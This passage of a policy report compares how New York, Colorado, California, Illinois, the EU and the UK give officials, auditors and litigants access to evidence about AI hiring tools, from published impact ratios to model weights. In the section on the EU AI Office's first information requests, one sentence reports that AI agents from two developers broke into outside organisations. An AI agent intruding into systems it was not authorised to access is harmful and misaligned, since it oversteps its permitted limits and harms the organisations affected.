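By this calculation, 70% of the impact ratios in audits that disclosed the number of unknown applicants could have been below 0.8. The calculation assumes that every unknown applicant belongs to whichever group the researchers are examining, which they acknowledge is unlikely, and it keeps the other groups' rates fixed. Because of these assumptions, the figure does not estimate how many tools fail the four-fifths rule. When the researchers assumed instead that unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as known ones, the share fell to 28%. They doubted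 that assumption too, because research on demographic data in employment suggests that people who leave these questions blank differ from those who answer.

Employers could narrow the range because they know what the tool decided about each unknown applicant, even if they don't know the applicant's race. Suppose it advanced 20 of the 50 and rejected 30. In the worst case for the group, all 30 rejected applicants belong to it and none of the 20 who advanced do, which gives a rate of 40 ÷ 130 and a ratio of 0.62. In the best case, only the 20 who advanced belong to it, so the rate is 60 ÷ 120 and the ratio is 1.0. Gerchick and colleagues recommend for this reason that audits report results for the unknown applicants, but the law does not require it.

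### Employers that published nothing

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students at Cornell University search the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work, with up to half an hour for each. They found audit reports at 18 employers and notices about automated tools at 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit. The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent other parts of the job market.

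These figures don't show how many employers broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website might have no automated tool, might use one in a way that falls outside the law's definition, or might be waiting for an auditor. It might have posted the report where nobody could find it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance," because an outsider can count the employers that complied but cannot tell which of the others had to. Of the 26 companies that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

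Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed people in the auditing industry for a companion study. Wright and colleagues report that several audit firms described clients that had commissioned an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Interviewees also said that many, if not most, tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. These accounts are second-hand, but auditors see results that researchers don't.

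The published audits therefore probably show better results than audits as a whole. Wright and colleagues found that only nine of the 386 ratios in their sample were below 0.8. They also learned that, before their study began, one employer had taken down a report with low ratios in two demographic categories, though the employer may simply have stopped using the tool in New York.

An employer has a financial reason not to publish its audit results. The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a low impact ratio on the company's website could help the plaintiff. Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may advise employers that breaking the publication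 rule is the smaller risk.

Gerchick and colleagues report that the auditors Groves and colleagues interviewed often struggled to get the data they thought they needed. The auditors also worried that the law leaves enough room for interpretation to let bad actors select favourable data. According to Wright and colleagues, employers and their auditors usually don't have direct access to the vendor's back-end systems or training data.

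### Three years of light enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The law firm DLA Piper summarises it in *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one instance of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 potential instances at the same companies.

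The city relied on complaints, but few people complained, and many complaints may never have reached the right office. When state auditors phoned the city's 311 helpline to raise concerns about hiring tools, operators misrouted 75% of the calls. Operators told one caller to take the complaint to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Both work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells bias audits under the law and so has an interest in stricter enforcement.

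Timko and Schmidt report that the 17 potential violations concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. City staff had made little use of their formal investigation procedures or of the technical experts at the city's Office of Technology and Innovation. The 32 companies came from Cornell and American Civil Liberties Union lists of employers with published audits. The comparison between city and state reviewers therefore shows how much the city missed at companies that had posted something, but not at the larger number that had posted nothing.

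The city agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints properly, consult the technical office, and use interviews, demonstrations of tools and reviews of system documentation. These last measures could give city investigators some access to records that the law does not give auditors. But the city said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them.

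Wright and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the law gave the department no power to investigate proactively. According to Timko and Schmidt, however, the Comptroller found that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely attempted it.

Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published in June 2025. In August 2026, Cunningham and Witt, in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, still described enforcement as quiet but warned employers that this did not mean the risk was low. The department has since become more assertive in general. The law firm WilmerHale reports in *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) that the department has a bigger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division under Sam Levine. He became commissioner early that year after leading consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale advises companies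 to inventory their automated hiring tools, among other systems, before the department contacts them. Levine's plan for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026).

The audit rules appear not to have changed. In July 2026, the city's rulemaking page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, still listed the 2023 text as the adopted rule, and the "updated" in its title refers to the revision before adoption. A month later, the department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page still carried its notice about enforcement starting in July 2023. The New York City Council passed a related measure, *Local Law No. 25* (2026), but it only requires a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees.

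### What access to the model would change

Access to model internals would not fix the most common failures. An employer could still decide that its tool is exempt, or hide an unfavourable audit, even if auditors had the model's weights. It might have more reason to, since a deeper audit would cost more and could turn up more damaging evidence. The weights also do not contain the race of an applicant who left the question blank, or show how one employer's applicants fared in data pooled from several employers.

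The auditor used randomly generated scores because it lacked basic access to the tool. It needed to run realistic résumés through the tool and record the results. A right to query the tool would be enough for that, and would also let auditors run paired tests, including tests for disability or age.

Access to records such as the vendor's prompt and code would help explain a low ratio, like the one for Asian women in the city's example. They would also show whether the vendor had changed the tool between audits, which Gerchick and colleagues often could not determine because the reports gave no version number.

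That leaves a smaller set of problems for which internal access could be decisive, namely a gap that the records don't explain or a factor that neither the historical applicants nor the auditor's test résumés triggered. One of Gerchick and colleagues' ten recommendations is that future laws consider letting auditors run any test they like on a system remotely, without seeing its weights, where feasible. Most of the others concern matters such as a central collection of audits, standard formats, missing data and enforcement.

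A city would also have trouble imposing such a duty on the right company. Wright and colleagues point out that New York can regulate employers within its territory but not developers and platforms based elsewhere. If the council simply added an internal-access requirement to Local Law 144, it would fall on employers, and an employer whose vendor rents a general-purpose model has no weights to hand over.

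## Colorado's repealed assessment duty and other US routes to evidence

New York's audit law makes employers publish figures about a tool's results but gives nobody a right to the documents behind them. By contrast, an act Colorado passed in 2024 would have made companies document how they used and tested their tools and give those records to the attorney general on request. It set no formula and required no independent auditor. The state repealed these duties in May 2026, before they applied. That leaves lawsuits as the main way for an outsider to find out why a hiring tool rejected someone.

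### What the 2024 act would have required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, important decisions about people, including decisions about jobs. It placed duties on "deployers", which in hiring are employers, and "developers", which are mostly the vendors of hiring tools. Both had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, whether through differential treatment or differential impact. In a suit by the attorney general, the court would have presumed that a company had used reasonable care if it had followed the act's more specific requirements.

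An employer needed a risk-management programme and an impact assessment, and had to repeat the assessment every year and within 90 days of any substantial modification to the tool. The bookkeeper's employer, for example, would have had to describe its résumé-scoring software's purpose, input data and outputs, the "metrics used to evaluate the performance and known limitations", and how it monitored the software. It would also have had to analyse whether the software risked discriminating and list what it had done about that risk.

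The act specified no metrics. An employer could have used paired tests, selection rates or the vendor's accuracy figures, and its own staff could have done the work. The assessment only had to include what was "reasonably known by or available to" the employer. Employers also had to conduct a separate annual review to ensure that the tool "is not causing algorithmic discrimination". This comes closer to an audit, but the act prescribed no method here either. Employers with fewer than 50 full-time staff could skip most of these requirements if they met certain conditions, such as not training the tool on their own data.

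Vendors would have had to give employers a summary of the types of training data and an account of how they had evaluated the tool for performance and discrimination before selling it. This was a limited kind of records access, because employers would have received only a description of the training data and vendors could have withheld trade secrets.

The attorney general could require developers to disclose this documentation within 90 days, and could demand an employer's risk policy, impact assessments and related records on the same terms. The act did not require a complaint or a suspected violation first. It exempted all the disclosed material from the state's open-records law, and companies could label material as a trade secret. The clause that let employers withhold trade secrets did not apply to the attorney general's demands. Employers and developers also had to notify the attorney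 general within 90 days of discovering that a tool had discriminated.

None of these provisions gave officials access to a model's weights or activations, or a right to query the tool. An official could have learned from the vendor's file that the vendor had never tested the effect of changing an applicant's name, but would have had to persuade someone else to run the test.

### Why Colorado repealed it

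When Governor Jared Polis signed the act, he warned of a "complex compliance regime" and wanted amendments, according to *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reports that companies also pushed back and that lawmakers had been trying to revise the act ever since. In December 2025, President Trump singled out Colorado's act in an executive order, arguing that a ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to produce false results.

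xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, then sued to stop the act. The attorney general agreed to hold off enforcement, and on 27 April 2026 a federal court blocked it while the case was pending, as Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, reports. The act had been due to take effect on 30 June. Both houses passed the replacement by large majorities and Polis signed it on 14 May.

The complaint about complexity is partly justified in hiring. An employer that rents its tool would have had to assess a system every year whose internals it could not inspect, and hundreds of the same vendor's customers might have written much the same assessment. But the act let employers hire a third party to do the assessment, and one assessment could cover several comparable systems.

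The best argument for the old duties is that an official could have asked for the file before anyone complained. Few rejected applicants know enough to complain about software, and New York's reliance on complaints produced very little enforcement. Consumer groups have kept up the pressure since the repeal, and in October 2026 the privacy organisation EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay urged stronger rules under the replacement act.

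Businesses want lighter requirements, or at least more time before they take effect. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations, and complained that the state had published no quantitative analysis of compliance costs. Nobody can measure the benefits of the 2024 act either, because employers never had to produce an assessment under it.

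### What the replacement keeps

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It reaches further than New York's law in one respect, because it covers a tool whose output is more than a minor factor in a decision and affects the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking applicants. If the bookkeeper's employer gave the software's score 30% of the weight and a work test 40%, the software would fall outside New York's law but probably within Colorado's. Tools that only summarise applications for a human reader are generally exempt.

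The new act's duties are much lighter, however. It drops the duty of care, the risk programme, the impact assessment, the annual review and the duty to report discrimination. It also drops the clauses that let the attorney general request documents without giving a reason. Vendors must still tell employers about a tool's intended uses, its known limitations and risks, and the categories of its training data "to the extent known", but they no longer have to explain how they tested for discrimination.

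Vendors and employers must keep "records reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance" for at least three years. A vendor's records must include version identifiers and changelogs, so an investigator could tell which version of a tool rejected an applicant. New York's published audits often lacked that information. But compliance now consists mainly of giving notices, correcting data and offering human review, so a company that never tests its tool for bias does not breach the record-keeping duty by having no test results.

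The attorney general can still investigate, because violations count as deceptive trade practices under the Colorado Consumer Protection Act, which allows the office to demand documents from companies it suspects of them. But officials now need grounds for suspicion, and the most useful documents may not exist. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time post. Companies will usually get 60 days to fix a violation before the state can sue. According to Crenshaw, the attorney general's office has said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust.

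Rejected applicants also lose the 2024 act's requirement that employers give them the "principal reason or reasons" for the decision. Under the new act, employers must instead describe the decision and the tool's role in it within 30 days. Applicants can then ask for a person to reconsider, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have enough information to understand the principal factors behind the output, but "without requiring disclosure of proprietary source code, model weights, or other trade secrets".

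This review is unlikely to expose a suppressed decision factor. If the model had marked the bookkeeper down for a foreign-sounding name, the reviewer might read the résumé and overturn the rejection, but would have no reason to suspect that the name had mattered or to check how the tool had treated other applicants.

The company that trained the underlying model may have no duties. A firm that makes a component of a hiring tool counts as a developer only if it designed, marketed or contracted for the component to be used in hiring decisions, or otherwise intended that use. It is exempt if the component was included in the tool without the firm's actual knowledge. A firm that sells access to a general-purpose model therefore has a good argument that the act does not apply to it, unless its contract with the tool's vendor mentions hiring.

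Colorado has yet to settle some details. Draft rules from August 2026 set out what employers must tell rejected applicants, who is qualified to review a decision and which records to keep, according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*. The state also asked the public to choose between two tests for when the law covers a tool. Final rules on notices and human review are due by 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page.

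### California and Illinois

California encourages testing without requiring it. Under state Civil Rights Council employment regulations in force since 1 October 2025, evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of such evidence, is relevant when someone sues over an automated hiring tool. A court can consider how recent and thorough the testing was, what it found and how the employer responded. Employers must keep data from these tools for four years. The regulations do not require an audit or give anyone access to a model, but they give employers a reason to create evidence of testing and plaintiffs something specific to request.

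Separate California rules, made under the state's privacy law, apply from January 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that people will be able to ask how an automated system processed their information, including the parameters and the specific output. A rejected applicant could in principle learn their score. But the rules cover only larger businesses and those that handle a lot of personal data, and only decisions made without real human involvement. The applicant has no such right if a recruiter understands the score, weighs it against other information and has the authority to depart from it.

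Illinois's HB 3773, in force since January 2026, makes it a civil rights violation for an employer to use AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, or to use ZIP codes as a proxy for one. The act requires employers to give notice that they use AI, but it doesn't require an audit or access to the model. A low impact ratio remains useful evidence in Illinois regardless of changes in federal policy, because the act prohibits discriminatory effects.

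### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. The EEOC then told its staff to close pending charges that rested only on disparate impact by the end of September 2025. In a June 2026 opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel argued that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional. Such opinions guide the executive branch but do not bind the courts.

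The retreat also affects access to evidence. When the EEOC investigates a charge, it can demand relevant records, by subpoena if necessary, before anyone files a lawsuit. If it closes the charge, the applicant can still sue, but has to draft a complaint without those records and persuade a judge that it is plausible.

The argument that evidence of why a tool made a decision should matter more relative to group ratios if more cases are decided on disparate treatment is partly right. An impact ratio of 0.7 does not show that a tool rejected any particular applicant because of race, and a plaintiff who has to prove disparate treatment needs evidence closer to that.

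But that evidence can come from outside the model. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court described one standard test of causation as changing one thing at a time and seeing whether the outcome changes. A paired test does this directly. If the bookkeeper's application fails under one name and repeatedly succeeds under another, a court can conclude that the name made the difference without examining the model's activations.

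Intent is harder to prove. Activations might show that a model used an applicant's sex, but not that anybody at the employer or vendor wanted it to, or even knew. Emails and internal test results could show what people knew and wanted. If a vendor's engineer reported in a message that women's names lower the scores, and the vendor decided to ship the product anyway, evidence of this would probably help a plaintiff more than a detailed analysis of the network. It might still not prove intent, because courts distinguish acting because of an effect on a group from acting in spite of it.

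Group ratios also keep some of their value. In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court accepted statistics as part of the proof that a company had a pattern of intentional discrimination. Federal age discrimination law still covers discriminatory effects under *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005). The June 2026 opinion was about Title VII, which does not cover age. The inference therefore holds best for federal claims about race and sex, and even there it supports paired tests and company records at least as much as access to weights.

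### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known lawsuit over hiring software relies heavily on disparate impact. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's recruiting software, and all of them turned him down. He sued Workday in federal court in California in 2023. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims proceed. She accepted that a vendor could be liable as an employer's agent if the employer had delegated part of the hiring decision to the vendor's software.

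In May 2025 the court allowed the age claim to proceed provisionally as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants aged 40 and over could join. Workday had said in a filing that employers using its software had rejected 1.1 billion applications during the relevant period. The court found that the applicants had enough in common to receive notice of the case, but it did not decide whether the software discriminated.

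That July, Lin ruled that the collective also included people whom employers had screened with HiredScore, an AI product that Workday had acquired. She ordered Workday to provide a list of customers that had switched on HiredScore's AI features. The order helped the plaintiffs, because applicants usually cannot tell which employers use which features, but a customer list does not show how the software scored anyone.

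Discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over evidence, can go much further. Under the federal rules, a party can request documents and data within the other side's control if they are relevant and proportionate to the needs of the case. For a hiring tool, that could include prompts, code, logs, internal bias tests and old versions of the software. A plaintiff could also ask to have an expert run test applications through the tool. A judge can protect trade secrets by limiting who sees them, for instance to the lawyers and their experts.

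A vendor that rents its model from a developer has no weights to hand over, so the plaintiffs would have to subpoena the developer. The developer could object that it is not a party to the case and that the request would expose its most valuable secret. To overcome those objections, the plaintiffs would probably need to show that the vendor's records and a set of paired tests left something important unexplained.

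Colorado's new act may give more people a reason to ask for evidence. When a plaintiff sues an employer and a vendor under the state's discrimination laws, the act requires fault to be divided between them by relative responsibility. It also voids contract terms that would make one pay for the other's discrimination. Each company will therefore want evidence that the other caused the discrimination, and a vendor might want to blame the model.

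Discovery is a limited substitute for audits. It comes after the harm, often years later, and only for plaintiffs whose claims survive a motion to dismiss. Confidentiality orders can keep the findings from other applicants and from regulators, and many cases settle before an expert submits a report.

### The Eightfold case

Two job seekers, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, are trying to get information to applicants without having to prove discrimination. They sued Eightfold AI, another vendor, in a California state court in January 2026. They allege that Eightfold collects information about applicants and scores them from zero to five on their likely fit for a job. They argue that this makes its output a consumer report under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the 1970 federal law that governs credit and background checks. Eightfold has denied the allegations and says it uses only data that candidates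 share or its customers provide.

If the plaintiffs are right, employers would have to tell applicants that they were obtaining such a report, and give them a copy before rejecting them because of it. Applicants could also ask Eightfold for their files and dispute any errors, such as a degree the software had recorded incorrectly.

However, the law was not written to explain predictions. The general right it gives people to see their files does not require a company to disclose "risk scores or predictors", so Eightfold could argue that it may leave the score out of an applicant's file. Even a complete report would show only the data the software held on one person and the rating it gave them, not which facts affected the rating. To find that out, someone would have to compare many applicants' reports or run paired tests on the tool.

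## The EU AI Act's inspection powers and the UK regulator's audits

In the United States, an outsider usually has to sue to find out how a hiring tool works. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets officials inspect these tools without a lawsuit. They can demand a vendor's documents and data, and sometimes its source code. For certain other products, an outside assessor can also examine a trained model's parameters, or weights. But most of the Act's duties for hiring tools do not apply until December 2027. In Britain, the data protection regulator has already inspected a group of vendors with their consent.

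The act calls the company that develops and sells a tool the "provider" and the company that uses it the "deployer". For hiring tools, these are usually the vendor and the employer.

### Which hiring tools count as high-risk

The act reserves its heaviest duties for high-risk systems. Annex III lists the uses that qualify. Point 4(a), reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, including those that target job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates. The European Commission's *Employment* page explains that such systems may perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination.

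A system on the list is not classified as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. Few screening tools are likely to qualify for this exemption. The European Commission gives the example of an employment agency whose software ranks candidates for vacancies. Caseworkers use the rankings, but the software is still high-risk because its recommendations affect which candidates employers hear about. Discussing the Commission's draft guidelines in its *Employment Spotlight*, the law firm McCann FitzGerald warns employers that having a human in the loop does not by itself change the classification.

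The EU's law is harder to avoid than New York's because it classifies software mainly by what the vendor intends it to do. The bookkeeper's employer could take its software outside the New York law by giving a work test more weight than the software's score, but the software would probably remain high-risk under the AI Act.

### Vendors check their own tools

Before selling a high-risk system, a vendor must check that it meets the act's requirements on matters such as data, documentation, logging, accuracy and human oversight. This check is called a conformity assessment. For all uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, including recruitment, the vendor does the assessment itself through "internal control", with no outside assessor, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page.

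The vendor assesses its own tool by following the three steps in Annex VI of the act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces as *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*. The vendor verifies that its quality management system complies with the act, examines its technical documentation to decide whether the tool meets the requirements, and verifies that its design and development process matches that documentation. If it is satisfied, it declares that the tool conforms.

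The file behind that declaration should be much more informative than a New York audit summary. It must describe the tool's design, any pre-trained systems from other companies, and the tests the vendor ran, including its measures of potentially discriminatory impacts. The vendor must keep the file for ten years. But the act prescribes no impact ratio or paired test and doesn't require the vendor to publish the results, so a vendor could choose a weak test, pass it and file the report without anyone outside the company reading it.

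The data requirements normally cover training, validation and testing data, but they apply only to testing data if developing a tool involves no model training. A vendor that only writes prompts for a rented language model may therefore have to examine its test résumés for bias, but not the text used to train the model.

### When an outside assessor can reach the weights

The alternative procedure, set out on the European Commission's *Annex VII* page, uses a notified body, an outside organisation that a government has approved to assess products. This body examines the vendor's quality system and technical file, and can have full access to the training, validation and testing data if it needs them. It can ask the vendor for more evidence or further tests, and it must run adequate tests itself if the vendor's tests do not satisfy it.

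As a last step, the notified body can examine the tool's trained model and its relevant parameters, which would be full internal access. It must make a reasoned request, the access must be necessary to assess whether the system conforms, and the body must first have exhausted all other reasonable means and found them insufficient. Laws protecting trade secrets and intellectual property still apply.

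Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems can go through this procedure, and their vendors may choose internal control instead if they have fully applied the relevant technical standards. A tool that scores résumés would not come under the biometric rules, but one that inferred applicants' age from video of their faces might. (The act bans most software that infers emotions at work.)

The Commission can move hiring tools to Annex VII, in whole or in part, without new legislation. It must first consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. The case for moving them would be stronger if officials found vendors approving tools that failed simple tests. But the move would do little for tools built on rented models, because the assessor would ask the vendor for weights that only the model's developer has.

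### What the 2026 amendments changed

The requirements for hiring tools were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU published the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, nine days before that date and postponed the requirements to 2 December 2027. The Omnibus cites delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities as the reason. It left the self-assessment rule for hiring tools unchanged.

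The requirements apply to a tool that was on the market before December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. A tool counts as on the market once the vendor has supplied the first copy, so a vendor that launches a tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same tool to new customers without complying. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

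Tools built on language models may not keep this exemption for long, because vendors have to switch models when developers retire old ones. If regulators treat a new underlying model as a significant design change, many tools will lose the exemption within a few years, though a vendor could argue that it has only replaced a component.

The Omnibus also makes some bias testing easier. The act already let vendors of high-risk tools process sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Employers now have similar permission, though no duty to use it. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic data, would not work. They also may not let other parties access the sensitive data under this provision, which could seriously hinder sharing it with an independent auditor. An auditor could still run paired tests on invented résumés.

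### Documents first, then code

Each EU country has market surveillance authorities, which check that products comply with EU law. The European Commission's *Article 74* page sets out their powers over AI systems. The table shows these powers and the others that might help someone investigate a hiring tool.

| Who may ask | What they can reach | What triggers the power |
|---|---|---|
| Market surveillance authority (Article 74) | Vendor's documentation and its training, validation and testing data | The authority needs it for its work |
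| Market surveillance authority (Article 74) | The tool's source code | It needs the code to assess conformity, and checks based on the vendor's data and documentation have failed to settle the matter |
| Equality body or similar authority (Article 77) | Documents and information, through the market surveillance authority | The body needs them to fulfil its mandate |
| Equality body or similar authority (Article 77) | A technical test of the tool, which the market surveillance authority organises | The documentation is not enough to establish whether someone broke fundamental-rights law |
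| The Commission's AI Office (Article 92) | A general-purpose model | Information from the developer is insufficient to assess its compliance, or the office is investigating an EU-wide systemic risk |

Under Article 74, officials can ask for a vendor's documents and data without a complaint or evidence of discrimination. Colorado gave its attorney general a similar power and then repealed it. The EU power is broader because officials can examine the data sets, remotely if appropriate, whereas Colorado only required vendors to describe theirs.

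An authority investigating the software that scored the bookkeeper might begin with the vendor's test reports and find that the vendor never varied applicants' names. It could then ask for the test résumés and look for gaps in them. If these checks did not settle whether the tool met the act's requirements, the authority could request the source code. The code might contain a filter that rejects people with foreign qualifications, or an instruction in the prompt to prefer candidates with no career breaks.

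Source code is less likely to explain a bias in the language model itself. Article 74 mentions source code but not the model's parameters. An authority might argue that its general powers to demand technical information cover parameters too, but the vendor can answer that lawmakers could have named them in Article 74, as they did in Annex VII.

An authority may also have a good way to test a tool without the vendor's help. EU product-safety law lets it acquire product samples under a cover identity, and Article 74 of the AI Act lets it use that power remotely. The authority could pose as an employer, buy a subscription and submit paired applications. The vendor would not know which account belonged to the regulator, so it would have trouble adjusting the tool for the test.

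Officials must keep what they obtain confidential. *High-risk AI transparency?* (2025) places these powers in a tradition of "qualified transparency", in which oversight bodies see material that the public does not. This arrangement partly addresses the trade-secret objection to access, but a rejected applicant may never learn what the officials found.

### Tests for equality bodies

Market surveillance authorities may know product rules well but have very little expertise in discrimination. Article 77 therefore involves the public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination. Under the original act, such a body could demand a high-risk tool's documentation directly. Since the Omnibus, it has to request the documentation through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain it from the vendor or employer if necessary. Bodies that have direct powers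 under other laws keep them.

According to the European Commission's *Article 77* page, an equality body can ask for a technical test if the documents do not show whether someone has broken the law. The market surveillance authority must organise the test within a reasonable time and closely involve the body that requested it. The article does not specify the kind of test, so it could be the act's clearest route to official paired testing. For example, an equality body could ask for several hundred runs of the bookkeeper's résumé under different names.

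The weakness is that the equality body needs a reason to ask for more than the vendor's documentation. If the file contains a poor test with reassuring results, an official has to recognise that the test is poor before arguing that the documentation is insufficient.

### Getting information from the model developer

A vendor cannot document a rented model well unless its developer cooperates. The act requires the two companies to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the developer will provide so that the vendor can meet its obligations. The Omnibus explicitly includes suppliers of AI models in this duty and adds fines for breaking it. The agreement does not have to include weights, and a developer might satisfy it with test results, a stable version of the model and permission to run large numbers of queries.

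Some employers ask a general chatbot to rank applicants instead of using a vendor's hiring tool. This is a high-risk use of a general system, and the employer can take on the vendor's legal duties. The company that supplied the chatbot must then provide documentation, information about known failures and targeted access for testing. But the supplier owes none of this if it clearly specified that customers must not turn the chatbot into a high-risk system. A sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave the employer responsible for a tool it has no right to investigate.

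*Article 75, EU AI Act* also lets a market surveillance authority ask the AI Office to enforce access to information about the underlying model if the authority has made every appropriate effort to get it and failed. The AI Office must then supply information relevant to whether the high-risk tool complies within 30 days. This addresses cases where the tool's vendor did not develop the model, but the AI Office decides what is relevant, and the article does not guarantee the authority a copy of the model.

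The AI Office supervises a hiring tool directly if the same corporate group makes both the tool and its model. It also supervises AI systems built into very large online platforms, so it would probably supervise a candidate-ranking feature on LinkedIn. It can inspect these companies' offices, appoint outside experts and auditors, and order the companies to provide access to their systems and explain them. The Omnibus sets penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a company refuses to comply with certain orders.

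### Evaluating a general-purpose model

The act grants its broadest technical access in its rules for general-purpose models. Under *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*, the Commission can first ask a developer for documents. *Article 92* then allows the AI Office, or independent experts appointed by the Commission, to evaluate the model itself.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the access an evaluator may get, which can include the model's weights and source code, the infrastructure that hosts it, and everything the developer's own employees can use. An evaluator may also "inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model", which appears to cover changing activations while the model processes a résumé. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging that would reveal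 what the evaluator was testing.

Neither trigger fits an ordinary hiring complaint. The first concerns the developer's obligations. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), these include, for most general-purpose models, documenting the model, adopting a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training content. None of these obligations requires the model to treat job applicants equally.

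The second trigger applies only to the most advanced models and to EU-wide risks. Developers of these models must address threats to fundamental rights, among other dangers. If hundreds of vendors used one model that marked down women's résumés, an equality body could reasonably call that a systemic risk. Its argument would be much weaker if the bias came from one vendor's prompt, and an evaluation of the model alone might miss that bias.

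### The first information requests

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It sent developers its first formal requests three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The subject of at least some requests became public in October. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, says that after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations, the AI Office asked both companies about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models.

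These are requests for information, the step before an evaluation under Article 92, and they do not concern hiring. The AI Office may also struggle to run many evaluations. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit's staff at 36 just before the powers took effect.

The powers in Articles 74 and 77 are in force, but officials have had little opportunity to use them on hiring tools. The rule that makes recruitment software high-risk does not apply until December 2027, and neither does the duty to compile the technical file that officials would ask to see.

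### The UK audits of recruitment vendors

Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has audited providers of AI hiring tools under existing data protection law, which requires companies to handle personal data fairly, accurately and transparently, and to collect no more of it than they need. In November 2024 the ICO published *AI tools in recruitment*, a report on its audits of companies that develop or supply software for finding, screening and selecting candidates.

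The ICO can compel an audit, but these companies took part by consent, and the ICO published the findings without naming them. Vendors that agree to an inspection may be more careful than those that would refuse, so the results are weak evidence of how common each problem is across the market. The audits also left out generative AI, such as chatbots, so they are a better guide to older matching and ranking tools than to tools built on large language models.

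In an ICO audit, inspectors mainly examine how a company handles data. They typically read policies and records, interview staff and check whether practice matches the paperwork. The recruitment audits covered how the vendors tested for accuracy and bias, what they told candidates, where they got personal data and how long they kept it. The inspectors had a good deal of records access, but the published report does not describe any analysis of weights or activations.

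Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. Some guessed a person's gender or ethnicity from their application, or just from their name, often without the candidate's knowledge or a lawful basis. The ICO considered these guesses too inaccurate to use for checking bias. It also found tools that collected far more information than they needed and kept it indefinitely to build large databases of potential candidates without their knowledge.

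The ICO also found better practice, with many vendors monitoring their tools for accuracy and bias and trying to improve them. But it warned that performing better than random selection does not prove that a tool is fair.

The office made almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted all of them in full or in part. The recommendations included collecting accurate demographic data directly from candidates, checking regularly for bias, explaining the use of AI and keeping less data. One company said it was adding information about AI to its privacy policies and reviewing how it reduced bias in training and testing. Accepting a recommendation only commits a company to act, and the report did not measure whether candidates from different groups fared more equally afterwards.

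The ICO has since focused more on employers. In its June 2025 strategy on AI and biometrics, it promised to examine automated decision-making in recruitment and publish its findings. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 then loosened the UK's restrictions on fully automated decisions but kept people's rights to contest them and ask for human intervention. The act also expanded the ICO's compulsory audit powers by letting it require a company to commission a report from an approved expert.

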